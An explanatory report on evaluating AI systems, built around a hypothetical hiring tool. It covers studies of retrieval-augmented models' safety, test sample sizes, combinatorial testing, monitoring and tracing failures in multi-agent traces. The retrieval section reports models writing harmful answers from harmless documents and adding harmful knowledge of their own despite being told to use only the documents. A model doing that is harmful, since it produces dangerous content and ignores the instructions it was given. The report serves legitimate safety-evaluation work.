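Harmful documents explain only a little of this. Two automated judges found that 5.3% of the sets of five paragraphs contained a harmful answer. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the questions with such a set and to 7.9% of the others. As a share of all questions, that is:

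- after harmful documents, 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 1.7%;
- after safe documents, 0.947 × 7.9% ≈ 7.5%.

About 82% of the model's unsafe answers therefore followed safe documents. An and colleagues read a sample and found two patterns. Sometimes a model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as using a document on countering climate-change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. At other times, it added harmful knowledge of its own, although the prompt told it to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that developers train models to refuse mainly on questions asked without documents, and that this training doesn't carry over to summarising documents because the task is too different.

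An and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt as well as adding documents, so some of the increase may come from telling the model to answer from sources. The relevance of the documents also varied from question to question, depending on what the retriever found.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the retriever and chose the documents themselves. They gave five models 346 harmful questions in four conditions:

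| Condition | Documents | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | None | The baseline for each model |
| Oracle | One contains the answer | Highest for all five models |
| On-topic | Related, but without the answer | Near or below the baseline for three models, slightly above it for Phi-4 and clearly above it for Qwen-2.5 |
| Random | Unrelated and harmless | Lowest overall |

The random condition shows that extra text alone does not make these models unsafe. But its low rate is partly misleading, because models often replied that the documents didn't contain the information, without objecting to the request. A vendor that tested its product with unrelated documents could mistake this for good judgement. An and colleagues found a similarly misleading result with Gemma-7B, which seemed unaffected by retrieval. It also refused 22% of harmless questions whose answers were in its documents,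 so it was probably bad at using the documents.

Related but harmless documents made most models less safe in the first study, but mainly one model less safe in the second. The studies used different models, judges and questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser built each question around a specific fact in a Wikipedia article, and without documents their models answered only 6% to 26% correctly. A model can't add harmful knowledge it doesn't have, so these questions may have given the models fewer chances to add any.

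They also disagree about how well a model's safety rank without retrieval predicts its rank with it. An and colleagues found that the order of the models from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same when retrieval was added, and concluded that the safest model without retrieval would probably be the safest with it. In the later study, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without documents, but Qwen-2.5 fell from third safest without documents to least safe when it received either the answer or related material. A vendor could use a ranking of models without retrieval to draw up a shortlist, but it would still have to test those models with its own documents.

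Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small, open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because asking commercial models the same questions would have broken their terms of service. They ran the benchmark once, in English, without the filters a product might have. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence about large commercial models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was robust in the earlier study, which is a reason not to assume that large commercial models would do as badly as the small ones.

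Agents that run their own searches have similar problems. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that agents became more likely to comply with harmful requests even when the pages they retrieved warned against the harm. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, attribute the loss of safety mainly to retrieval itself and much less to the amount of text. An and colleagues also found that a single document could change a model's behaviour, but in their tests more documents made it worse.

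### Choosing the test conditions

An evaluator should start with the configuration people use and check that it is the one running. Gringras had to throw out 2,000 records because of the Gemini mistake. The test can also interfere with the system. When Gringras tried another scaffold with GPT-5.2, the benchmark's instructions stopped the scaffold from working properly in all ten cases. For the hiring system, submitting CVs through the product, as applicants do, is safer than pasting them into the language model with special instructions for the test.

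If the result is bad, an evaluator can look for the cause by changing one factor at a time. Gringras changed only the wording of the instructions to review an answer for bias, and every version made the same four calls to the model. Mild wording changed each model's accuracy on bias questions by less than 4 points, but aggressive wording lowered it by between 2 points (Opus 4.6) and 22 points (Mistral Large 2), so the number of calls was not the cause. Most of the errors were on questions whose passages contained the answer, where models more often replied that they couldn't tell. A recruiter's AI assistant with similar instructions might call a well-documented applicant's experience "unclear".

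The four document conditions can also be adapted to fairness. The evaluator could prepare 200 pairs of records that differ only in whether the applicant worked through a two-year period or spent it on parental leave. She would then compare the scores within each pair when the language model receives:

- no criteria;
- the job's criteria, including the rule that excuses leave;
- the same criteria without that rule;
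- the criteria for an unrelated job.

If applicants who took leave lose 9 points when the model is given no criteria and 1 point when it is given the full set, the model tends to penalise leave and the rule largely prevents it. The system's fairness then depends on the retriever finding that rule every time. Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when factors are combined, like those of the biased agents in the previous section, so she should test any repairs together before the vendor releases them.

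She also has to check the scorer separately in each configuration. Suppose she counts explanations that penalise leave by searching for the word "gap". If a scaffold produces longer explanations, they may contain the word more often, including in sentences that excuse the gap. If 10% of explanations penalise leave in both configurations, but the search wrongly flags another 2% of the short explanations and 12% of the long ones, the scaffold will appear to add 10 points of unfairness. Reading 100 explanations from each configuration would probably expose the error. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran a similar check on their own scorers. In a sample, people agreed with 95% to 96% of the automated judge's decisions about whether answers were accurate, but with only 85% of its decisions about why a model had refused.

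Some outputs can't be scored. With map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus 4.6's multiple-choice answers were unreadable. Counting them as unsafe gives a loss of 14.7 points, and leaving them out gives 10.7. The right choice depends on what happens to unreadable outputs in use. In the hiring system, an application without a readable score might never reach the recruiter, so an evaluator measuring the effect on applicants should count it as a failure.

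## Deciding how much testing is enough

Suppose the vendor rebuilds the hiring system as an agent and lets each employer choose one of five language models, one of four prompts and one of three retrieval settings, and switch each of six tools on or off. That gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 2<sup>6</sup> = 3,840 configurations. Scores can change with the configuration, as Gringras found, so the vendor can't assume that a result from one will hold for the rest. Whether the vendor can test them all depends on how many runs each one needs.

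### What a clean result rules out

An evaluator wants to know how often the system reveals an applicant's pregnancy to the recruiter. She puts n applications through one configuration and sees no such failure. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 95% confidence, she can rule out any rate that would make the chance smaller than 5%. To find the boundary:

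1. Set (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, so that n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a complication can claim only that the risk is probably below 1 in 100.

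Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an evaluator needs 29,956 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Testing all 3,840 configurations this way would take about 115 million runs, which would cost about $1.15 million at one cent each. If one of 30,000 runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

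Whether 1 in 10,000 is the right target depends on the number of applicants and how bad a mistake would be. Kaur shows how to account for the severity of a mistake. Suppose the evaluator thinks the failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. Completing 520 runs without a failure, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, multiplies the odds of the higher rate by (0.999 / 0.9995)<sup>520</sup> ≈ 0.77, so its probability falls only from 50% to 44%. If releasing the worse system would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the evaluator needs 9,204 clean runs before release becomes the better choice.

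The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent. If the evaluator writes 1,200 CVs and makes 25 variants of each, she has 30,000 CVs, but variants of one CV tend to pass or fail together. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants of each CV and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, and her 30,000 CVs count as roughly 8,800 independent ones. Kaur warns that this is only a first approximation for rare failures.

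Repeating the same input shows whether a system responds to it consistently. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), one run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict of 20 runs for only 92.5% of prompts. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that 81.7% of the prompt-model combinations it tested produced no failure in three runs, and that a small subset produced most of the failures. An evaluator should therefore test many different CVs to estimate the average failure rate, but repeat each CV to find the ones the system handles badly.

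A low average can hide a problem for one group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, applies the rule of three to subgroups by age and gender. If 10% of the 30,000 applications mention parental leave and testing finds no problems, the upper bound on the problem rate for those applicants is 1 in 1,000, ten times the overall bound.

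The evaluator can use the hazard analysis to reduce the number of test runs she needs, because it suggests where failures are likely. Suppose the system can reveal a pregnancy only when the applicant mentions it, and 1 applicant in 1,000 does. If she runs 300 such applications without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100 among them and 1 in 100,000 among all applicants. Reaching the second bound without targeting these applications would take 300,000 runs. However, that bound doesn't cover failures that occur by routes she didn't think of.

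Evaluators can also make the failure more common during testing. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs per model typically produce no failures, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't give an estimate of it. Its method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's scores for possible next words, counts the resulting failures, and uses them to estimate the fine-tuned model's failure rate. A vendor that rents its language model from another company may not have access to those scores.

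### Finding a gap between groups

A group disparity requires a different calculation, because no single run can reveal one. Suppose 50% of applicants who never took leave score above 60, compared with 45% of those who did. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting this gap and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people she needs in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560,

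or about 1,600. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the sample.

Real groups are seldom equal in size. If one applicant in ten has taken leave, the evaluator needs about 860 people who took leave and 7,800 who did not. An employer with 1,000 applicants has only 100 in the smaller group, so a gap must be about 15 points for the employer to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When such an employer reports "no significant difference", the gap could still exceed its 5-point limit.

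She needs far fewer people if she uses matched records that differ only in the leave, like those in the previous section. If mentioning leave drops 6% of records below 60 and lifts 1% above it, about 220 pairs give her the same 80% chance. But matched records measure only the effect of mentioning leave, not the effect of other differences between the groups, such as how recently people earned their certificates.

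### Testing combinations of settings

Software engineers had too many configurations to test long before language models. One of their solutions is combinatorial interaction testing, which covers every combination of a few settings instead of every complete configuration. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as well established and widely used for highly configurable software. Three of the agent's tools show how it works:

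| Test | Employer lookup | Portfolio search | Memory of past applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

For any two tools, these four tests include all four combinations of on and off. Testing every configuration would take eight tests. But none of the four has all three tools on, so the evaluator would miss a failure that occurs only when all three are on.

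The agent's nine settings form 251 different pairs of values, and each configuration contains 36 of them. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of model and prompt, and a configuration can contain only one, so covering every pair takes at least 20 configurations. Covering every triple takes at least 5 × 4 × 3 = 60. The table gives lower bounds for these and larger combinations, so a real set of tests may need more:

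| What the tests cover | Configurations needed, at least | Runs at 30,000 each, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 20 | 600,000 |
| Every triple | 60 | 1.8 million |
| Every set of four | 120 | 3.6 million |
| Every set of six | 720 | 21.6 million |
| Every configuration | 3,840 | 115 million |

The case for stopping early comes largely from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reported that failures in several kinds of software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that one or two factors caused most failures, and that progressively fewer failures required three or more. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes an earlier study of 15 years of medical device recalls,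 which found one error that required four conditions at once. It also cites estimates that testing pairs of conditions could identify 50% to 97% of software faults. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, NIST's summary of six studies, reports that the most complex failures involved four to six factors, but calls the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Combinatorial testing* reports that nobody has since found a failure involving more than six.

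This evidence may not apply to the hiring agent. Kuhn and colleagues treat covering combinations as equivalent to exhaustive testing only when the variables have a small set of discrete values and the software's behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. The agent's settings meet the first condition, but applicants' CVs don't. An agent that chooses its next step after reading the last result is unlikely to meet the second condition.

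Random outputs also weaken the method. In conventional software, a faulty combination will often fail every time an engineer tries it. But if a prompt and a tool together cause a failure in 1% of the agent's runs, a single run will miss it 99% of the time. So the evaluator still needs to run each configuration she selects many times.

For disparities, the main worry is small effects that add up. Suppose each of the six tools lowers leave-takers' pass rate by 1 percentage point and doesn't change anyone else's. Any two tools together lower it by 2 points, which is within the employer's limit, but all six lower it by 6, which exceeds the limit. A set of tests can cover every pair of tools without including the configuration with all six switched on. If the evaluator tests 1,600 people from each of two groups in each of 20 configurations, she needs 64,000 runs and could still miss this breach.

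Researchers have nevertheless used the method to look for unfairness. *FairSense* (2025) uses it to choose which configurations to simulate when studying long-term fairness, and *Fairness Testing* (2022), a survey, describes studies that use it to generate varied test data. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that earlier uses in deep learning aimed at diverse tests and coverage, not at predicting how interactions affect a model's behaviour. The method is therefore a good way to choose which configurations to test, but finding no unfairness in those doesn't establish that the untested ones are fair. The evaluator should add the configurations that most employers use and the one with every tool turned on. The vendor could also offer fewer options. Testing ten approved configurations 30,000 times each would take 300,000 runs.

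### When a supplier changes a part

Test results apply only to the versions tested. If the AI developer updates one of the five language models, the results for the 768 configurations that use it no longer apply, while those for the other 3,072 remain valid. With a 20-configuration design that covers every pair, the vendor has to retest only four of the 20. The document reader is part of every configuration, so an update to it affects them all.

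The vendor can reduce the retesting by comparing the old and new versions of the document reader. Suppose it runs 10,000 saved CVs through both, and 200 of the records change. The language model receives the same input as before for the other 9,800 CVs, so the vendor needs to rescore only the 200. If no records change, the update could still affect up to 3 CVs in 10,000, by the rule of three.

This shortcut doesn't extend to the recruiter, because higher scores for some applicants can keep others from getting an interview, as with the certificates that the document reader used to miss. The vendor also can't use it for a new language model, which may change any score. The tests of the document reader remain valid after such a change, but the vendor has to repeat the tests of the scores, the filter and the recruiter, because the filter receives new explanations and different applicants may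 reach the recruiter.

The vendor may not know that a supplier has changed something. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 with more than 250 participants. Some participants said it was hard to keep up with rapid releases from vendors, and others asked how often to re-evaluate a system, which the report lists as an unsettled question. The vendor can partly address this by submitting the same few hundred applications every day and investigating if the scores shift. This would probably catch a large unannounced update, but not a change that affects one applicant in 10,000.

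### Watching the system after release

Before release, evaluators have to guess what real inputs will look like. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless the test inputs are linked to the real ones. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks. Monitoring avoids much of the guesswork because it uses real applications and the recruiter's real decisions.

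*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating the question of how much testing is enough as a statistical problem. The auditor states a constraint, such as a gap of no more than 5 points between groups' interview rates, keeps estimating the risk that the system violates it, and intervenes when that risk is too high. It is a position paper and does not test the whole proposal on a deployed system.

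Repeated checking increases the chance of a false alarm. If the employer tests for a gap every month and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a system with no gap has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>). Some sequential methods control the risk across all the checks, and Vadlamani and colleagues suggest building on them. These methods usually require stronger evidence at each check before raising an alarm.

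Monitoring can also be too slow. An employer with 1,000 applicants a month, 100 of whom have taken leave, would need almost nine months to collect a sample large enough to detect a gap between 50% and 45%. If the AI developer updates the model every three months, the sample will mix results from three versions. A small employer might never see a rare failure. If it has 5,000 applicants a year and the failure affects 1 in 10,000, it has a 61% chance of seeing no failures that year. A vendor that combined data from 200 such employers could expect about 100 failures a year, but it would have to collect sensitive information about a million applicants. Rao and colleagues list privacy risk as one of the barriers to monitoring.

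Some other questions stay open no matter how much data evaluators collect. Correct answers are often late, expensive or unavailable, and the employer still doesn't learn how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. It could interview a random sample of low scorers to get some direct evidence of wrongful rejections.

Monitoring also doesn't settle what counts as unfair. The news organisation ProPublica found that the false positive rate of COMPAS, or how often the tool wrongly labelled people as likely to reoffend, differed by race. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool met a different definition of fairness, based on whether scores meant the same thing for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data.

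They would count an audit as a success if its findings lead to an updated system that passes. But if the hiring system's vendor adjusts it until the gap disappears among last year's applicants, it may have fitted the system to those people, and the gap may remain among others. The employer needs to test the repair on new applicants, and at 1,000 a month, that could take another nine months.

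## Tracing a failure to the part that caused it

If the vendor repairs the wrong component, it may spend months testing the repair before it discovers the mistake. Before making a repair, it needs to identify which component caused the failure and at which step. This is called failure attribution. The main evidence is usually a trace, which is a record of the steps, messages and tool calls in one run.

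### The earliest error that mattered

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failed run by what would have happened without it:

1. Pick a step at which an agent made a mistake.
2. Replace it with a correct step, keep the earlier steps, and let the later ones adjust.
3. If the run would now have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error.
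4. If several mistakes are decisive, the earliest one is the cause.

In symbols, Z(τ) is 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and τ<sup>(i,t)</sup> is the same run after someone corrects what agent i did at step t. The mistake is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0.

In the parental-leave case, the earliest decisive error is that the document reader omitted the leave from its record. If the record had included it, the language model would have had both the leave and the rule that excuses it. The supplier could object that the document reader worked as intended, as parts often do in accidents. The definition doesn't settle whether the omission was an error, because someone first has to decide what a correct record would contain.

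Several steps can meet the definition. The recruiter could also have saved the applicant by opening the original CV, so the document reader gets the blame only because it came first. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent makes up a fact and a second agent, whose job is to check it, misses the error, they attribute the failure to the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. By that standard, the cause is the recruiter's rejection if her job includes comparing low scores with the CVs. The employer would therefore go to different people for a repair depending on which definition it used. Neither definition can identify the employer's target of 200 applications a day as the cause, because the target isn't a step in the run.

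An analyst who imagines a corrected run and assumes that every later step would have gone well will too often judge early mistakes to be decisive. Rerunning the system with the mistake corrected avoids this assumption, but agents behave differently from run to run. If an agent fails at a task half the time, about half of its reruns will succeed even without the correction. The evaluator therefore has to compare failure rates over many reruns, with and without the correction.

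When no single correction would be enough, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one example, three agents had to find the character missing from a piece of code. The answer was a backtick, but the system answered "k". A web-browsing agent had returned incomplete definitions at step 8, a coordinating agent had passed them on unchecked at step 9, and an assistant had made up a solution at step 12. Wang and colleagues concluded that correcting step 8 or step 9 would help without fully solving the problem, and that correcting step 12 would help most. Their method simulates the corrected runs and measures how similar the new answers are to the right one, but it is hard to say what being partly right would mean for a one-character answer.

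### When repairs only work together

Joint causes are easier to describe with failure rates. Suppose the hiring system has two faults. The document reader omits parental leave (A), and the retriever doesn't fetch the rule that excuses it (B). The evaluator tests applicants who took leave and counts how many wrongly score below 60:

| Repairs | Wrongly scored below 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A only | 20% |
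| B only | 20% |
| A and B | 5% |

To excuse the leave, the language model needs both information about the leave, which A supplies when repaired, and the rule that excuses it, which B supplies when repaired. An evaluator who tests one repair at a time would therefore conclude that neither component matters, although repairing both prevents three-quarters of the failures.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, avoid this mistake. The evaluator considers every order the vendor could make the repairs in, and averages each repair's effect across those orders. Whichever of A and B comes first has no effect, and the other then removes 15 percentage points, so each repair gets (0 + 15) / 2 = 7.5 points.

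These values divide the credit but don't show which repairs the vendor needs. Suppose instead that either repair alone cuts the failure rate to 5% and adding the other changes nothing. Each repair again gets 7.5 points, because whichever is made first removes all 15. The vendor now needs only the cheaper repair, whereas in the original case it needed both. The evaluator should therefore give the vendor the whole table as well as the Shapley values.

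Testing every combination of repairs soon becomes impractical, as does testing every combination of faults. Evaluators can sensibly start with pairs of components that supply information for the same decision, such as the document reader and the retriever.

### Repairing a captioning system by hand

An evaluator can measure the effect of repairing a component before anyone has built the repair, by having people do the component's work. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) gave an influential early demonstration in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using a system that captions photographs. Its three components were a visual detector that listed words for what was in the image, a language model that turned those words into 500 possible captions without seeing the image, and a reranker that chose the best caption.

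Paid online workers first judged the captions for 1,000 images. In other tasks, workers corrected a component's output, for example by removing an object that wasn't in the photograph. The researchers put the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components, and had workers judge the new captions.

| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
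| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The reranker was the most useful part to improve, although the system's designers had expected it to be the visual detector. The full set of repairs cost $1,850, probably much less than rebuilding the wrong component would have.

Nushi and colleagues identify three reasons why it is hard to assign blame in such systems. One is that quality is a matter of degree. Several components may each be only partly right, so the evaluator can't simply look for the broken one. Another is entanglement, where the quality of one component's work depends on another's. In one example, three components were each partly responsible for a caption that mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had suggested the word with a low score, the language model had built an unlikely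 sentence around it, and the reranker had picked that sentence.

The third reason is that improving one component can make the system's output worse. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead.

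Across all 1,000 images, the evidence for entanglement and for repairs that make results worse is weaker than the examples suggest. Repairing each of the three components separately produced gains that add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from repairing all of them together, so their contributions were nearly additive. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, and correcting only the objects gave a better result (69.1%) than correcting both (68.0%). Differences of about one point could be chance in a sample of this size. Entanglement clearly affected individual captions, but the researchers could still rank the three components.

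The repairs were also close to the best possible, because people made them. A vendor whose new document reader catches only half of the missing leave should expect a smaller improvement than a test with hand-corrected records would show. Some repairs slightly worsened captions that workers had already found satisfactory, so an evaluator of the hiring system would need to check whether a repair that helps on average harms a particular group.

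### Finding the step in a long record

Repair tests need a short list of possible causes. In a run with 100 steps, reading the trace may be the only practical way to get one. To see whether software could identify the causes from a trace, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were questions that required web searches, files and other tools. For 126 of the runs, a program had assembled a team of agents for the task. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system.

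Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes a run, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers. The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the same agent and step in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the trace, keeping the half that seemed to contain the mistake.

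The table averages the results for the two kinds of system, and for tests with and without the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps come from two different methods, although the paper's summary attributes both to "the best method." The best result for steps was only slightly better than guessing, and all three methods almost always failed on the longest traces, those with 93 or more steps.

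Zhang and colleagues found the methods more useful for analyzing many failures together. On the Magentic-One runs, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause, which could help a vendor decide what to improve first. But a method that always picked the web-browsing agent would have passed the same test, and the most frequent cause overall may not be the most frequent for applicants who took leave.

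Several newer methods did much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the point where the failure became visible. It traces which earlier steps supplied the information used there, and separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves up to four candidates, and a language model judges which one, if corrected, would have prevented the failure.

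The results of 2026 are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed what the method could see and, in one case, the benchmark:

| Study | Failures tested | Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, program-built teams | Outputs | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | Outputs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
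| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, program-built teams | Outputs and correct answer | – | 53.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | Outputs and correct answer | – | 24.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | Full traces and correct answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | TraceElephant | The same, plus reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |

In the original study, the best methods that weren't given the correct answer found the right step in 16.6% of the program-built teams' runs and 8.8% of Magentic-One's. Liao and colleagues clearly improved on both figures, roughly tripling the first and nearly quadrupling the second. Their lead over the best previous method is less certain, because it is only about two of the 58 Magentic-One runs and five or six of the 126 program-built runs. Their method also found the right step in only about 40% of the program-built runs with three newer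 language models, compared with 50% with GPT-4o. This may be because they had fitted its instructions to GPT-4o.

Chen and colleagues argue that Who&When leaves out information developers would normally have. It records what each agent wrote, but not everything the agent received. The inputs matter because an agent that ignores a fact can write exactly the same thing as one that never received it. The researchers say that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, nobody could reliably find the cause from the outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete inputs, settings and tool records. When they hid the inputs and settings, the share of steps one method identified correctly fell from 30% to 17%.

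Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, one of the tested systems. The method identified 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. The same problem could affect the hiring system, which loses the information about parental leave at the first step.

Even the experts sometimes disagreed about which component or step caused a failure. In the first round of labelling TraceElephant, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A vendor can use these methods to choose which repairs to test, but a method that picks the wrong step half the time or more is too unreliable to justify a repair by itself.

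### Checking each part for consistency

All of these methods start with a run known to have failed. Many components have no set of correct outputs to compare with. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) avoids the need for these by making a harmless change to the input and checking whether each component's output stays consistent.

Their main example is a railway inspection system, in which one model detects objects and passes some of them to other models, such as one that reads speed signs. The researchers add fog, snow, blur or noise to an image and run the system on both versions. They wrote rules for what should stay the same. For example, the detector must not find new objects, and a sign must keep its label. SETA then takes the runs where at least one component broke its rules, counts how often each component did so, and converts these counts into shares of the blame.

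In the hiring system, a harmless change might be saving the same CV in a different file format. Suppose an evaluator does this for 100 CVs, and the language model's score changes for 20. In 12 of those 20, the document reader's record changed too. The document reader therefore deviated in 60% of the failures and the language model in 100%. Dividing each rate by their sum gives the document reader 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5% of the blame and the language model 1.0 / 1.6 = 62.5%. But in those 12 cases, the language model may only have responded to a different record. It is clearly at fault only in the other 8, where it gave different scores to identical records.

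Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their shares show only correlation. The evaluator could test for a cause by borrowing Nushi and colleagues' method, putting the original record back into each of the 12 changed runs and checking whether the original score returns.

The experiments provide limited support for SETA. In one, the researchers used it to estimate the accuracy of three image classifiers, and the estimates were within two percentage points of the true figures. But the classifiers worked independently, so the experiment did not test whether SETA can trace an error from one component to the next. The railway results are also inconsistent with the paper's formula. The components' shares should add up to 1 for each kind of change, but they add up to 0.85 for fog and 0.25 for one type of noise.

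A component can also be consistent but wrong. SETA would not flag a document reader that omits parental leave from every version of a CV unless someone had written a rule that the record must mention leave. The person writing the rules therefore needs a hazard analysis, or some other reason to think that leave matters.

### What incident reports leave out

Benchmarks contain failures that researchers collected for study, while reports from working systems could show which failures occur in practice. In *Compound AI System Reliability*, Paul and Nandy (2026) sorted 150 incidents into 23 types, but how they gathered the incidents limits what we can conclude from the numbers.

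Of the 150 incidents, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, mostly from two popular toolkits for building applications with language models. The other 53 came from a small number of organisations. Each incident had to have a documented cause and to have either visibly affected users or triggered an alert to staff. These criteria exclude failures that nobody noticed or that nobody could explain, which are the ones an evaluator most needs help with.

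Within this sample, the incidents were spread fairly evenly over five categories:

| Where the failure began | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 |
| Text generation | 31 |
| Tools | 29 |
| Coordination of components | 28 |
| Exchange of data between components | 24 |

Paul and Nandy report that in 51% of the incidents the system kept running and passed its automatic checks while its outputs were wrong. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to discover these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In one case, a scheduled job changed the model that encoded the documents but not the one that encoded users' questions. The retriever then returned mostly irrelevant documents, and the system wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained. Since the sample leaves out failures that nobody noticed, the true share is probably higher.

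At least one of the examples is doubtful. The paper describes a threshold that changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 as two programs exchanged data, so an equality check failed and 23% of the results disappeared. But the languages involved, Python and TypeScript, normally store these as the same number, so the check would have passed. The taxonomy is useful as a list of things to look for, but the evaluator shouldn't use its percentages to estimate how often her own system will fail in each way.

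### Tracing a disparity

The most common types in that taxonomy are technical faults, such as outdated indexes and slow tools. Who&When and TraceElephant likewise contain tasks that a system got wrong. A group disparity is harder to trace because it shows up only when many runs are compared. An applicant's trace may show a score of 58 with a sensible explanation, but not that similar applicants without a period of leave usually score 62.

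The cause may not be in the trace of the person who lost out. Suppose the recruiter raises low scores, but only for applicants from firms she knows. If those firms employ few parents, parents will get fewer of the interviews. A rejected parent's trace contains no mistake, because the recruiter left the score alone, as she does for most applicants. The unfair steps are in the traces of the applicants she helped, so a search limited to failures would miss them.

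The repair test still works if the evaluator replaces the failure of one run with the gap between groups. She runs the same applications through the system with each combination of repairs, and measures the difference in the share of each group that scores above 60:

| Repairs | Gap |
|---|---|
| None | 12 points |
| Document reader only | 10 points |
| Retriever only | 12 points |
| Both | 3 points |

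Repairing the document reader first removes 2 points, and repairing it second removes 9, for an average of 5.5. Repairing the retriever first removes none, and repairing it second removes 7, for an average of 3.5. Together they account for 9 of the 12 points, and the other 3 have some other cause. The simulated repairs of the recommender's components worked similarly, although the researchers did not test every combination.

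This needs far more data than tracing a single error, since each row of the table compares groups. It also covers only the steps up to the score, which leaves out the recruiter. She may remember applications she has already seen, so to include her, the evaluator could divide new applicants at random between the versions.

### What separate parts make visible

Nushi and colleagues could repair the captioning system by hand only because each component had a clear input and output that people could understand. The hiring system meets this condition at most of the boundaries between its components, so the vendor could add leave to the document reader's records by hand and rescore them.

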